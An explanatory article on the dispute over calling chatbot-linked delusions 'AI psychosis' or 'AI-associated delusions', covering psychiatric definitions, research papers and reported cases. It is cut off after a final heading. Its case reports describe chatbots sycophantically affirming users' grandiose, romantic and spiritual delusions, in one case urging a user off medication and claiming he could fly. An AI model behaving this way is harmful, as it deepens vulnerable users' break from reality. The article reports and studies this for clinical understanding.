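# "AI psychosis" and "AI-associated delusions": the dispute over what to call delusions that develop with chatbots

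## Psychosis, delusion and vulnerability in clinical use

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for cases in which a person loses touch with reality during long conversations with a chatbot. AFP's *'I applied to be pope'* (May 2026) describes the case of Tom Millar, a 53-year-old former prison officer in Sudbury, Canada. In April 2025 Millar asked ChatGPT about the speed of light and, as he remembers it, it replied that nobody had ever thought of things this way. Within weeks he had sent dozens of papers to scientific journals, believing he had solved fusion energy and found the single theory of physics that Einstein looked for. He talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day and used it to write an application to succeed Pope Francis. A hospital twice admitted him to its psychiatric ward against his will. He no longer believes he discovered anything.

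Millar says that "AI psychosis" fits what he went through, and much of the press uses the term. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026, Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues proposed "AI-associated delusions" instead. Their term refers to one symptom rather than a whole syndrome, and it leaves the cause open.

Psychiatrists used the terms "psychosis" and "delusion" long before chatbots existed. The clinical meanings are stricter than the everyday ones, though less settled than an outsider might expect.

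### Psychosis

*Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes psychosis as "a collection of symptoms" that involve some loss of contact with reality. Like heart failure, it is a syndrome, a recognisable set of symptoms that several illnesses can produce. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression can all cause it, as can Parkinson's disease, dementia, some prescription medicines, alcohol or drug misuse, and lack of sleep. Some people experience psychosis but are never diagnosed with a lasting disorder. NIMH cites estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, most often between the late teens and the mid-20s. Millar was far older, which is less common but well within what clinicians see.

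DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, sorts the symptoms of psychotic disorders into five groups, which a 2026 review, *Psychosis in multiple sclerosis*, sets out:

- delusions, which are beliefs that hold firm against the evidence;
- hallucinations, such as hearing voices that nobody else hears (engineers also call a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", an unrelated use of the word);
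- disorganised thinking, which a clinician infers from speech that is hard or impossible to follow;
- grossly disorganised or abnormal movement, including catatonia, a state in which a person may barely move or respond;
- negative symptoms, meaning the loss of something normally present, such as facial expression or the will to start things.

An abnormality in one group of symptoms can be enough for a psychotic disorder, though each diagnosis has further conditions. It is disputed whether delusions without the other symptoms should count as "psychosis" in the chatbot cases.

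The two sides of the naming dispute are arguing over whether to apply a word that has no agreed boundary, and the diagnostic manuals offer little help. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a critique of the popular label, Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, two philosophers who study mental illness, note that DSM-5 and ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, usually leave psychosis undefined. The 1980 edition of the DSM defined only the adjective "psychotic", as "gross impairment in reality testing". Reality testing is the capacity to tell one's own wishes and imaginings from the outside world. Nielsen and Osler object that this wording makes psychosis sound all-or-nothing, when in practice clinicians have to judge a person's grasp of reality against a particular social and cultural background.

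### Delusions and the beliefs that resemble them

DSM-5 describes delusions as "fixed beliefs" that a person does not give up when the evidence goes against them. According to *I was trying to save the world*, a 2025 study of meditators, the most common kinds across cultures are delusions of persecution (others are planning to harm me), reference (ordinary events are signs meant for me) and grandeur (I have special powers or gifts). Millar's discoveries would fall under grandeur.

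*Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief* reproduces a longer definition from the same manual's glossary. This definition adds that the belief is false, that it rests on a wrong inference about the external world, and that other members of the person's culture or subculture do not ordinarily accept it. Together, the two definitions give a rough way to tell a delusion from similar beliefs.

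A mistaken belief is the easiest to distinguish from a delusion. An amateur who thinks he has found an error in Einstein's work, but drops the idea once a physicist shows him the mistake in his algebra, was simply wrong. The distinction depends on how the person responds to correction and has little to do with the size of the error. When nobody wanted to hear about Millar's breakthroughs, he withdrew from people and spent his days with the chatbot.

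The definition's clause about culture excludes religious belief, so an article of faith is not a delusion, however little evidence there is for it. For example, a belief in past lives is not a symptom in someone who grew up among people who share it.

Overvalued ideas are harder to distinguish from delusions, and psychiatrists have drawn the line in two ways. *Understanding delusions* (Kiran and Chaudhury, 2009) defines an overvalued idea as an unreasonable idea that the person holds with at least some doubt. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a paper on violent extremists, defines it as a rigid and absorbing belief that the person relishes and defends, and that others in their culture or subculture share. A conspiracy theorist with no doubts and ten thousand fellow believers online therefore has a delusion by the first definition and an overvalued idea by the second.

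*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, describes Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter who already believed in past lives. In spring 2025, ChatGPT began to produce messages about lives she had supposedly lived and a soulmate she would soon meet. At first she thought this was crazy. She asked repeatedly whether it was real, and the answer was always yes. On 27 April she went to a beach to meet the soulmate, who did not exist, and on 24 May she went to a Los Angeles bookshop. She kept believing after the first failure but stopped after the second. Bond reports no diagnosis, and it would be rash to supply one from a news story, but a conviction that began in doubt and survived only one contradiction by events falls roughly where the textbook categories blur.

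The clause about culture raises a further difficulty. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, a later article on how the design of AI systems affects belief, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) compare the chatbot cases to extreme overvalued beliefs. They see one important difference, which is that agreement in a human group reflects some social consensus, whereas a chatbot's agreement often reflects only the user's own beliefs. The belief then feels shared to the user, even though no community holds it.

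Nielsen and Osler accept the DSM-5 wording only as a rough description. Following earlier critics, they hold that any of the classic marks of a delusion (certainty, resistance to correction, impossible content) can be missing from a delusion. They think that "false belief" misses a deeper change in how the person experiences the world and other people. That may well be right, but it is hard to check from newspaper interviews and chat logs, which make up much of the evidence.

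### The diagnoses among which clinicians sort the cases

No diagnostic manual contains "AI psychosis", so a clinician who meets such a patient has to choose among existing categories.

A person with delusional disorder has one or more delusions that last at least a month, has few or no other psychotic symptoms, and otherwise functions fairly normally. The disorder is rare, affecting about 0.2% of the population by the manual's best estimate, according to Palo Alto University's *What is Delusional Disorder?*

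Mania, the hallmark of bipolar disorder, is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, typically with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and reckless decisions. When it includes delusions or hallucinations, clinicians call it mania with psychotic features, and the delusions are often grandiose. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker whom AFP also interviewed, gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app around "Eva", the character that ChatGPT played for him. He had no history of mental illness but was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. He doubts the diagnosis because the first signs normally appear much earlier than age 50.

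Schizophrenia is a lasting illness in which delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech usually occur with negative symptoms and a marked decline in work, relationships or self-care. DSM-5 requires signs of the illness for at least six months.

First-episode psychosis is the first period in which a person has clear psychotic symptoms, whatever illness turns out to cause them. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* describes how ICD-11 includes "first episode" as a label for the course of an illness. At that stage, doctors often cannot yet tell which illness the person has. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a patient who left hospital with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis".

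Morrin and colleagues also ask clinicians to consider obsessive–compulsive disorder, in which the patient repeatedly returns to the chatbot for reassurance, as well as the effects of drugs, and dementia or other brain disease. They also know of cases that look like mania without clear delusions, in which the user works with the chatbot on a project the user considers hugely important and stops eating and sleeping properly. A single label for all of these would cover conditions that need different treatment.

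### Vulnerability and stress

The stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977, is the usual explanation in psychosis research for why one person falls ill when another, doing much the same thing, does not. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, the Montreal psychiatrists Hudon and Stip (2025) explain that under this model, a psychotic disorder appears when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can adapt to. The vulnerability may come from genes, brain development, early trauma or habits of thought. The more vulnerable a person is, the less stress is needed to bring on the disorder.

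Suppose two colleagues barely sleep in the week before a deadline. One has a brother with schizophrenia and, since her teens, has had spells of suspecting that strangers were talking about her. By Friday she is certain that the office printer is sending her messages. The other is exhausted and bad-tempered, but she sleeps through the weekend and is well on Monday. The same week affected them differently because the first woman started much closer to her limit.

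Everyone has a limit beyond which stress can cause psychosis. Brás, Costa and colleagues (2022) write in *ONLY IN DREAMS* that sleep deprivation can cause distorted perception, hallucinations and delusions even in healthy people. Their own patient, a 41-year-old woman, isn't an example of this, because she had already had one episode of disturbed mood with psychotic symptoms after a period of total insomnia. She had then stayed well without medication until the episode they describe. But in *Sleep disruptions and the pathway to psychosis*, Kim, Prasad and colleagues report on a patient with no psychiatric history who became acutely psychotic while sleeping badly. Under the model, either this patient had a vulnerability that nobody had noticed, or the stress was severe enough to cause psychosis without much vulnerability, and a single case can't show which.

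The chatbot cases have the same ambiguity. "No history of mental illness" describes a person's medical record, and someone with a clean record may still have a high inherited risk. Millar had post-traumatic stress disorder from his prison work, but it is not known whether this made him more susceptible to delusions. Morrin and colleagues find that people in the reported cases commonly had earlier proneness to psychosis, unstable mood, isolation, insomnia or compulsive internet use. Some patients were taking stimulants or the dopamine-boosting drugs prescribed for Parkinson's disease. Nobody has yet measured how much any of these factors raises the risk.

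In the model, a chatbot could both add stress and weaken protection against it. It is available all night, and Hudon and Stip suggest that emotionally charged sessions may raise arousal and cut into sleep. They also suggest that an isolated user may come to rely on the chatbot in place of people who would contradict a strange idea. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, repeats the points about sleep and withdrawal. But six of the seven articles it covers on AI psychosis are conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. This account of what happens to patients is therefore a plausible hypothesis that still needs data.

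### The months before a first episode

Psychosis usually develops gradually. For months, and sometimes years, before a first episode, a person may sleep badly, withdraw from friends, grow suspicious, neglect washing, or become absorbed in unusually intense ideas. Clinicians call this phase the prodrome. According to NIMH, treatment commonly starts more than a year after clear psychotic symptoms begin.

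This slow start makes the timing of chatbot use hard to interpret. A man who begins talking to ChatGPT through the night in April and is in hospital by June may have become ill because of those conversations, or he may have been sleepless and talkative because he was already becoming ill. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, compares this to a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, though nobody thinks the showers cause the mania. Morrin and colleagues also leave the direction of cause open, and add that a frightened person whose world has begun to seem unpredictable might turn to a chatbot for reassurance. People in the early stages of a first episode of psychosis were already typing questions about their strange experiences into search engines. Unlike a search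 engine that returns a page of links, a chatbot carries on the conversation.

### Chatbots and sycophancy

The chatbots in these cases run on large language models, which are mathematical functions that developers have adjusted, using enormous amounts of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train the models further to give helpful and polite answers, partly by having people rate their answers. To answer a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model produces a continuation piece by piece. Many chatbots can now look things up, but their answers can be fluent and convincing even when they are false.

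The model works from the whole conversation, so the user's words shape every reply. After forty messages that treat a cosmic mission as real, another that does the same is a natural continuation. Many products also carry notes from one session to the next, so closing the window does not remove the theme.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and the term doesn't imply a motive. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings makes such answers more frequent. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a paper on how chatbots might amplify delusions, describes sycophancy as "validating without reality-testing". *A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, an article from McGill University, gives a mild example. The writer told a chatbot about noticing repeated numbers everywhere. It mentioned the frequency illusion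 (once people notice a thing, they keep noticing it) but also brought up "angel numbers". When the writer described a faint hum at night, the chatbot talked about "vibrational information".

People with psychosis have long worked the technology of their time into their delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, argues that the chatbot cases mostly continue that history, though it acknowledges that chatbots converse with their users, unlike books and films. Hudon and Stip explain that in cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist keeps the patient's trust while using questions to loosen a rigid belief. A sycophantic chatbot, by contrast, is warm but does not question the belief.

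A chatbot's sycophancy depends on its developer's choices and can change from one version to the next. In April 2025, the month Millar asked about the speed of light, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, then withdrew it within weeks and admitted it was too sycophantic. The company told AFP that GPT-5, released in August, cut the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's mental health standards by 65 to 80 percent. Millar, who was still convinced of his discoveries at the time, found a way to switch back to the older model.

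## "AI psychosis": origin, definitions and defenders

In August 2023, before anyone had verified a case, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried ChatGPT and similar programs himself and had a gut feeling that they could be risky for such people, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Dolan (2025) explains in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that Østergaard thought this "cognitive dissonance" could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot also agreed with far-fetched ideas.

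He had no patients to describe, so he made up examples. One imaginary user believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Another believed that he and ChatGPT had devised a climate plan that would save the planet. Less than two years later, Tom Millar came to believe something similar about fusion energy.

### From editorial to headline

Few people read the editorial at first. Dolan reports that it rose from about 100 views a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as newspapers and magazines began to publish stories that resembled the examples Østergaard had invented. *Rolling Stone* described a teacher whose partner had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor, which gave him titles such as "spiral starchild". *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer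 simulation. By his account, it told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It also encouraged him to give up his medication and told him that he could fly if he believed it completely.

The name came from this coverage. *Futurism* used "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline by the end of June, and in August *Time*, the BBC and *The Washington Post* all used "AI psychosis" in theirs. The *Post*'s explainer, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), compared the phrase to "brain rot" and "doomscrolling", which also spread online before anyone had studied what they described. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in the article that there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories" and no good evidence yet. A month later O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, recorded the term as a recent arrival on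 the mailing list of the American Dialect Society, whose members collect new words. The post quoted *WIRED*, which called "AI psychosis" the "catchier definition" that had taken off in headlines.

Østergaard's own wording stayed closer to his original question. The title of his follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), again includes the word "delusions". He sent it to the journal on 24 July 2025, after users, relatives and reporters had written to him about similar episodes, and the editors accepted it two days later. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" chatbots could cause delusions, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it. He wanted doctors to publish proper case reports, and researchers to interview patients and run experiments with volunteers.

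The phrase "AI psychosis" was already in wide use when most of the stories behind it had come from users and their families rather than from doctors. It's impossible to tell from a magazine interview whether the partner whom ChatGPT named "spiral starchild" was psychotic or had an intense spiritual enthusiasm that alarmed the person he lived with.

### What the published definitions cover

The researchers who took up the phrase had to decide what it covered, and they drew the line in very different places.

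In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) gave the broadest definition of "AI psychosis", as the "onset or exacerbation of adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged interaction with generative AI. They meant it to cover mood disorders, unhealthy attachment and emotional dependence as well as psychotic symptoms. They suggested that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" (LLM stands for large language model) might be more precise, but kept "AI psychosis" for simplicity. Their experiment, which tested how chatbots respond to simulated users, did not need such a wide definition, because the scripted conversations deal with romantic, grandiose or referential delusions.

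In October 2025 Adrian Preda used a stronger term, "AI-induced psychosis", in a special report for *Psychiatric News*, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper. In the passage that Nielsen and Osler quote, Preda calls it "a complex clinical syndrome". Besides psychotic symptoms, it includes changes in mood and behaviour, disturbances of bodily functions such as sleep and appetite, poor judgement and little awareness of being ill. In the association's podcast episode about the report, *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, the practical advice to clinicians is to watch for warning signs in thought, mood, behaviour and sleep, make the patient safe, and pause the use of the chatbot. But nearly everything Preda lists also occurs in mania with psychotic features, so only the chatbot sets the syndrome apart.

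Hudon and Stip use the term more modestly, "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label", meaning an aid to thinking about how a chatbot might shape the onset or form of a psychotic experience. They propose no diagnosis and make no causal claim. They also distinguish their cases from the older kind in which a technology merely features in someone's delusion. In *Reports of 'AI psychosis' in patients are emerging*, written for Australian doctors, Hudon (2026) called the term "an emerging shorthand". A shorthand is hard to limit to its intended use, though, and Hudon and Stip themselves go on to ask who is "most susceptible to AI psychosis", which is how people talk about a disease.

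In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) define the condition by delusional beliefs that emerge or intensify with sustained AI use. Unstable mood and poor judgement may accompany them. They chose this definition partly because hallucinations and disordered thought appear far less often than delusions in the available accounts. Their "AI psychosis" therefore covers much the same people as the "AI-associated delusions" of Morrin and colleagues.

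Joshua Au Yeung, the lead author of the broad 2025 definition, has since moved to a narrower one. The definition in *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) requires psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. The paper places milder effects under "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation", a spectrum from small shifts in a person's thinking to overt illness.

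The table shows which of three versions of a hypothetical case would count as "AI psychosis", or as "AI-induced psychosis", the term Preda uses. In the first, a woman with an anxiety disorder starts asking a chatbot about her headaches every night. After six weeks she worries more than before and sleeps four hours a night, but she knows that the worry is out of proportion. In the second, she has also become convinced that the chatbot is revealing a tumour her doctors are hiding from her. In the third, she has no such belief but hears a voice in the small hours when nobody is there.

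| Definition | Anxiety and insomnia only | With the delusion | With the voice, no delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preda | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hudon and Stip | No | Yes, if the chatbot shaped it | Yes, if the chatbot shaped it |
| Olisaeloka and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Nielsen and Osler use the same combination of anxiety and insomnia to challenge the 2025 definition. They argue that someone whose worry and sleeplessness get worse has not lost her grasp of reality and usually recognises her symptoms as symptoms. This seems clearly right, and the 2025 paper supports it. Au Yeung and colleagues divide the development of "AI psychosis" into four phases, with loneliness, curiosity and anxiety in the first and delusional ideas appearing only in the second. Under this scheme, the woman with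 the headaches is at risk of "AI psychosis", yet she already meets their definition of it.

The definition that Olisaeloka and colleagues published in *BJPsych Open* excludes a patient who hears voices but has no delusion, even though hearing voices is one of the most typical psychotic symptoms. They might reply that they were describing the reported cases, few of which involve voices.

### The charge that the label covers too much

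The narrower definitions address the case of the anxious user, but Nielsen and Osler object more broadly that they can't see what the cases have in common apart from the AI. The label covers people whose existing illness got worse as well as people who seem to have fallen ill for the first time. It also covers both a user who thinks a chatbot has put her in touch with angels and a user who has fallen in love with a chatbot.

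Nielsen and Osler draw on a distinction that the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers made between the form of an experience and its content. A person can remember, imagine or hallucinate a white mouse. The mouse is the content, and a doctor can learn little from it about what is wrong. Similarly, a conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in delusional disorder, schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment, so it would make no sense to group patients by that belief. Nielsen and Osler think that grouping patients by the involvement of AI risks the same mistake. They add that the forms of delusion in the chatbot cases (messianic, grandiose, persecutory, romantic) all occur across many disorders, so form does not unite the cases either.

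Some researchers who use a version of the label concede the point about mixed cases. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, prefer "AI-induced psychosis", although they say that they do not mean "induced" causally. They think the reported cases probably include:

- psychotic illnesses in which AI merely supplies the theme of the delusions;
- psychosis that AI-related stress has brought on in vulnerable people;
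- overvalued ideas that a sycophantic chatbot has reinforced, in people who do not meet the criteria for a psychotic illness;
- mood disorders with psychotic symptoms whose content involves AI.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the existing reports are not enough to tell these apart reliably, which is a serious problem for counting cases or comparing treatments. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that we cannot tell from this figure whether these people had psychosis or AI-associated delusions. The estimate also could not be compared with a count based on the 2025 definition, because that count would include people with anxiety or low mood.

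In everyday speech, the label is applied even more broadly. The Harvard psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis". Torous worries that people in whom a chatbot really may have induced psychosis will be overlooked among everyone else given the label. Nielsen and Osler worry about the effect on those other people. Companies design companion chatbots to win trust and affection, so a user who becomes attached to one is responding much as the designers intended. We do not consider a viewer ill for mourning a film character. If people expect others to call them psychotic, they may hide the attachment from the relatives and doctors who could notice when it turns into something worse.

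A mixed category can still be useful. "Psychosis" covers many illnesses, and doctors treat it as the start of an investigation. "AI psychosis" could work the same way if it led doctors to ask about chatbots and then look for the underlying illness. The danger is that they might stop at the label, because the word "AI" seems to explain the delusions in a way that "psychosis" alone does not.

### Air looms, webcams and chatbots

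Nielsen and Osler also deny that there is much new to name. They borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles" from a 2003 paper on schizophrenic delusions by Thomas Stompe and colleagues. The phrase means that the content of delusions follows the culture while their forms stay much the same. The psychologist Paul Meehl similarly remarked that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having learned about Jesuits.

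Machines have featured in delusions for as long as psychiatrists have kept detailed records. James Tilly Matthews, the subject of an 1810 book, believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who believed that "currentors" were tormenting him with a machine that put disturbing images into his head. By 2004 psychiatrists were discussing whether the experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis.

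In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the Swedish psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson add the mass media to this history. Patients in different decades have believed that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages, and people with psychosis have also incorporated books, films and music into their delusions. Carlbring and Andersson conclude that "AI psychosis" is a "contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology".

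Unlike a television broadcast, a chatbot answers the user. A woman who believes that a newsreader is speaking to her in code has supplied the message herself. But if the newspaper's account of Torres's case is accurate, the chatbot told him in writing that he was a Breaker. For this reason, Augustin and colleagues argue that AI may help to build a delusion, whereas older technology only featured in one. Hudon and Stip point to the chatbot's constant feedback and its mirroring of the user's emotions.

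A personalised social media feed falls somewhere between a radio and a chatbot. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review from August 2026, explains that such feeds can match a user's interests so closely that they feel like being watched, which fits beliefs about surveillance and persecution. A chatbot's fluent replies encourage users to attribute intentions to it, which the review links to delusions of reference.

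The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlbring and Andersson acknowledge that chatbots converse, and they use two short example dialogues to show how this may change the risk. In one, the chatbot goes along with grandiose and referential beliefs. In the other, it acknowledges the user's distress, offers another explanation and encourages the user to seek help. A radio can't respond to a listener in either way. Nielsen and Osler think the relationship between user and chatbot may be new to psychiatry. They describe an "existential drift", in which a person's sense of what is real gradually moves away from the world other people share, while the chatbot's agreement may leave the person feeling that somebody still shares their view of reality. They don't regard this drift as psychosis in itself, but they believe it may contribute to psychosis.

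The chatbot's replies are a good reason to think that delusions can develop in a new way. But to establish a new illness, researchers would have to show that these patients differ from others with psychosis in their symptoms, in how the illness develops or in what helps them. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest one possible difference. People in the reported cases often withdraw from human company but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot, whereas in schizophrenia the wish for company itself may fade. They acknowledge that this pattern partly reflects how they framed the cases and that nobody has validated it.

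### Why people keep the label

Critics of the term "AI psychosis" have trouble avoiding it. *WIRED* headed its sceptical article of September 2025 "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All". T. Parnell's 2026 paper in *AI & SOCIETY*, which cites Clegg's *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My*, is titled *Stop calling it "AI psychosis"*. Nielsen and Osler also use the phrase in their title. Anyone looking for these objections will probably search for the term the critics want to retire. A frightened relative looking for help will search for it too, having seen it in the news.

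Au Yeung and colleagues make the fullest case for recognising the condition, although they also set out the arguments against it and do not claim that it belongs in the diagnostic manuals. They argue that a familiar name may help clinicians notice a pattern they would otherwise miss and prompt them to ask about chatbots when someone has new psychotic symptoms. They compare this to gaming. The American Psychiatric Association listed Internet Gaming Disorder in DSM-5 as a condition for further study, and the World Health Organization later added Gaming Disorder to ICD-11. They think these additions made doctors more aware of problematic gaming.

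They expect further benefits if clinicians can agree on criteria. Researchers could study how common the condition is and who is at risk. Regulators could log cases much as they log the side effects of medicines. Doctors could develop specific help, such as exercises that teach patients to check what a chatbot has told them. Recognition might also lead insurers and health services to take patients more seriously.

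Nearly all of this would follow from any agreed term. A hospital could add a question about chatbots to its assessment form under the heading "AI-associated delusions", and a regulator could keep a register under the same name. The popular label may even hinder research, since two teams can use it and study different kinds of people. "AI psychosis" has one advantage over its rivals, which is that the public already knows it, and this matters most in politics.

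Even Nielsen and Osler, who object to the term, agree with its defenders that a provocative term can force a public conversation and make it harder for AI companies to avoid responsibility. Events since 2025 give this some support. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General warned leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI" endangered the public, and told them to add safeguards. In 2026 the British charity Mind began a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health. Au Yeung and colleagues also credit public discussion of the problem with new safeguards and research funding from within the industry. No one can say how much the name contributed, since the stories would have been shocking under any name. Nielsen and Osler doubt that the pressure lasts. They note that OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5, then made it friendlier again within weeks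 after users complained that the new model was cold.

### In the journals since March 2026

Morrin and colleagues proposed "AI-associated delusions" as an alternative to "AI psychosis" in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. The older term still appears in prominent places, though some who use it are more cautious about it than others.

In June, Olisaeloka and colleagues used "AI psychosis" in the title of their *BJPsych Open* article and wrote that the term had "gained traction across clinical, research and public discourse". They call it provisional. Their opening lines shorten "AI-induced, or -associated, psychosis" to "AI psychosis", so the shorter term can mean either that AI caused the illness or only that the two are associated. In August, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* used "AI psychosis" as a section heading.

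The American Psychological Association's magazine, *Monitor on Psychology*, distanced itself from the phrase in its September issue. The headline of *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) has the phrase in quotation marks, and the line underneath uses "AI-induced psychological harm", which is broader than psychosis and more definite about the cause.

In October, *JAMA Psychiatry* published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which goes further by spelling out the term in its title without quotation marks. The researchers searched the records of a large academic medical centre to estimate how common the condition is. They use "AI psychosis" for emerging or worsening psychotic symptoms linked to chatbots, which is close to the narrower definition of 2026 and excludes the woman with the headaches.

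Morrin has also used the phrase. *An Echo Chamber of One*, which came out in August with Morrin and Au Yeung as joint first authors, is subtitled *Should AI Psychosis Be a Distinct Clinical Entity?* The paper uses "AI psychosis" only to refer to the popular label and calls the condition itself "AI-associated psychosis".

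## "AI-associated delusions": what the Lancet Psychiatry paper says and why it chose the term

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues argued for the term "AI-associated delusions" in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. The article is a Personal View, the journal's format for argued opinion. Its twelve authors, most of them at King's College London, gathered 20 cases from the news media and looked for patterns. It is not a study of patients or a systematic review, which would need a fixed protocol for finding and selecting every relevant study. The details below come from the abstracts of the preprint and a conference version, the group's later papers, an interview with one of the authors, and accounts by outside writers.

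Thomas Pollak, a consultant neuropsychiatrist in London and the last of the paper's twelve listed authors, described on *The Thinking Mind Podcast* how the project began. At the end of 2024, the group was interested in people who already had a diagnosis of psychosis and were using chatbots in ways that might feed their delusions. Around March or April 2025, reporters began to describe similar episodes in people with no such diagnosis. The group started to ask what these people's delusions were about and whether they resembled those of people with schizophrenia.

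The group's practical proposals reflect its original interest in existing patients. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes the "digital safety plan" that the preprint recommends. A patient who has recovered from an episode writes instructions for the chatbot, ideally with a clinician. The instructions list the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of relapse, and give the chatbot permission to intervene gently if these return. The patient can also write a message for the chatbot to display later, when they may be losing touch with reality. The authors call for urgent trials of such tools, so the plan is not yet a tested treatment.

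### Three themes and a common path

Morrin and colleagues sorted the cases by what users came to believe. Some thought they were having a spiritual awakening, had a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Others believed that the chatbot was sentient or godlike. A third group fell in love with the chatbot and mistook its imitation of affection for real love.

Drawing on the appendix of cases, Tong and colleagues describe one user who set out to save the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" co-written with a chatbot. Another received the title "spark bearer" for bringing a chatbot character called "Lumina" to life.

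Many of the stories the Lancet group used as evidence come from *The New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and *Futurism*. Their reporting also helped to popularise "AI psychosis", the label the group rejected. Augustin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Lancet paper, cite that paper for an allegation that matches Eugene Torres's account of a chatbot telling him he could fly.

Fifteen of the 20 cases involved grandiosity, and at least nine progressed from practical use to fixation, according to *We Build Around It*, valethrum's Substack response to the paper. Valethrum, an advocate of AI companionship, praises the paper's care but disputes part of its framework.

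According to Sapatkin's summary of the preprint, a chatbot first helps with everyday tasks and the user comes to trust it. The user then brings it personal, emotional or philosophical questions. The authors think the chatbot's tendency to validate the user and keep the conversation going then amplifies whatever theme matters most to the user. The user responds by talking to it more, and drifts further from what other people accept as real.

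The authors compare this drift to a "jailbreak", in which someone gets a chatbot to produce forbidden material by escalating in small steps that each look harmless. Pollak explains that even in early 2025 a chatbot would almost certainly have contradicted a user who suddenly announced that he could fly. But if the user began by saying that he felt unusually energetic, a series of small, agreeable exchanges could lead to the same claim.

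This account of how a conversation might go wrong is believable, but nine of 20 is less than half, and the order of events does not show what caused them. A person who is becoming manic might move from asking about spreadsheets to asking about the meaning of the universe, whatever the chatbot replied.

The list of themes depends partly on the reader. Tong and colleagues found four in the appendix. They added persecution and conspiracy, citing a chatbot that told a user who wanted revenge, "You should want blood." Sim, in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT, lists the types as grandiose, romantic and paranoid. Pollak acknowledges paranoid elements but says they were not the main theme, unlike in much psychosis. He thought the grandiose missions looked more like the delusions of mania.

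Valethrum objects to the theme of romantic attachment because saying that a chatbot "mimics" love assumes that the user's attachment rests on a mistake. According to valethrum, the paper concedes that "the perceived degree of AI's intentionality is not always an obvious delusion". This is a fair point about users who merely wonder whether a chatbot is conscious, since philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness requires. It doesn't help much with a user who is certain that a chatbot has chosen them to save the world.

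### How the wording changed

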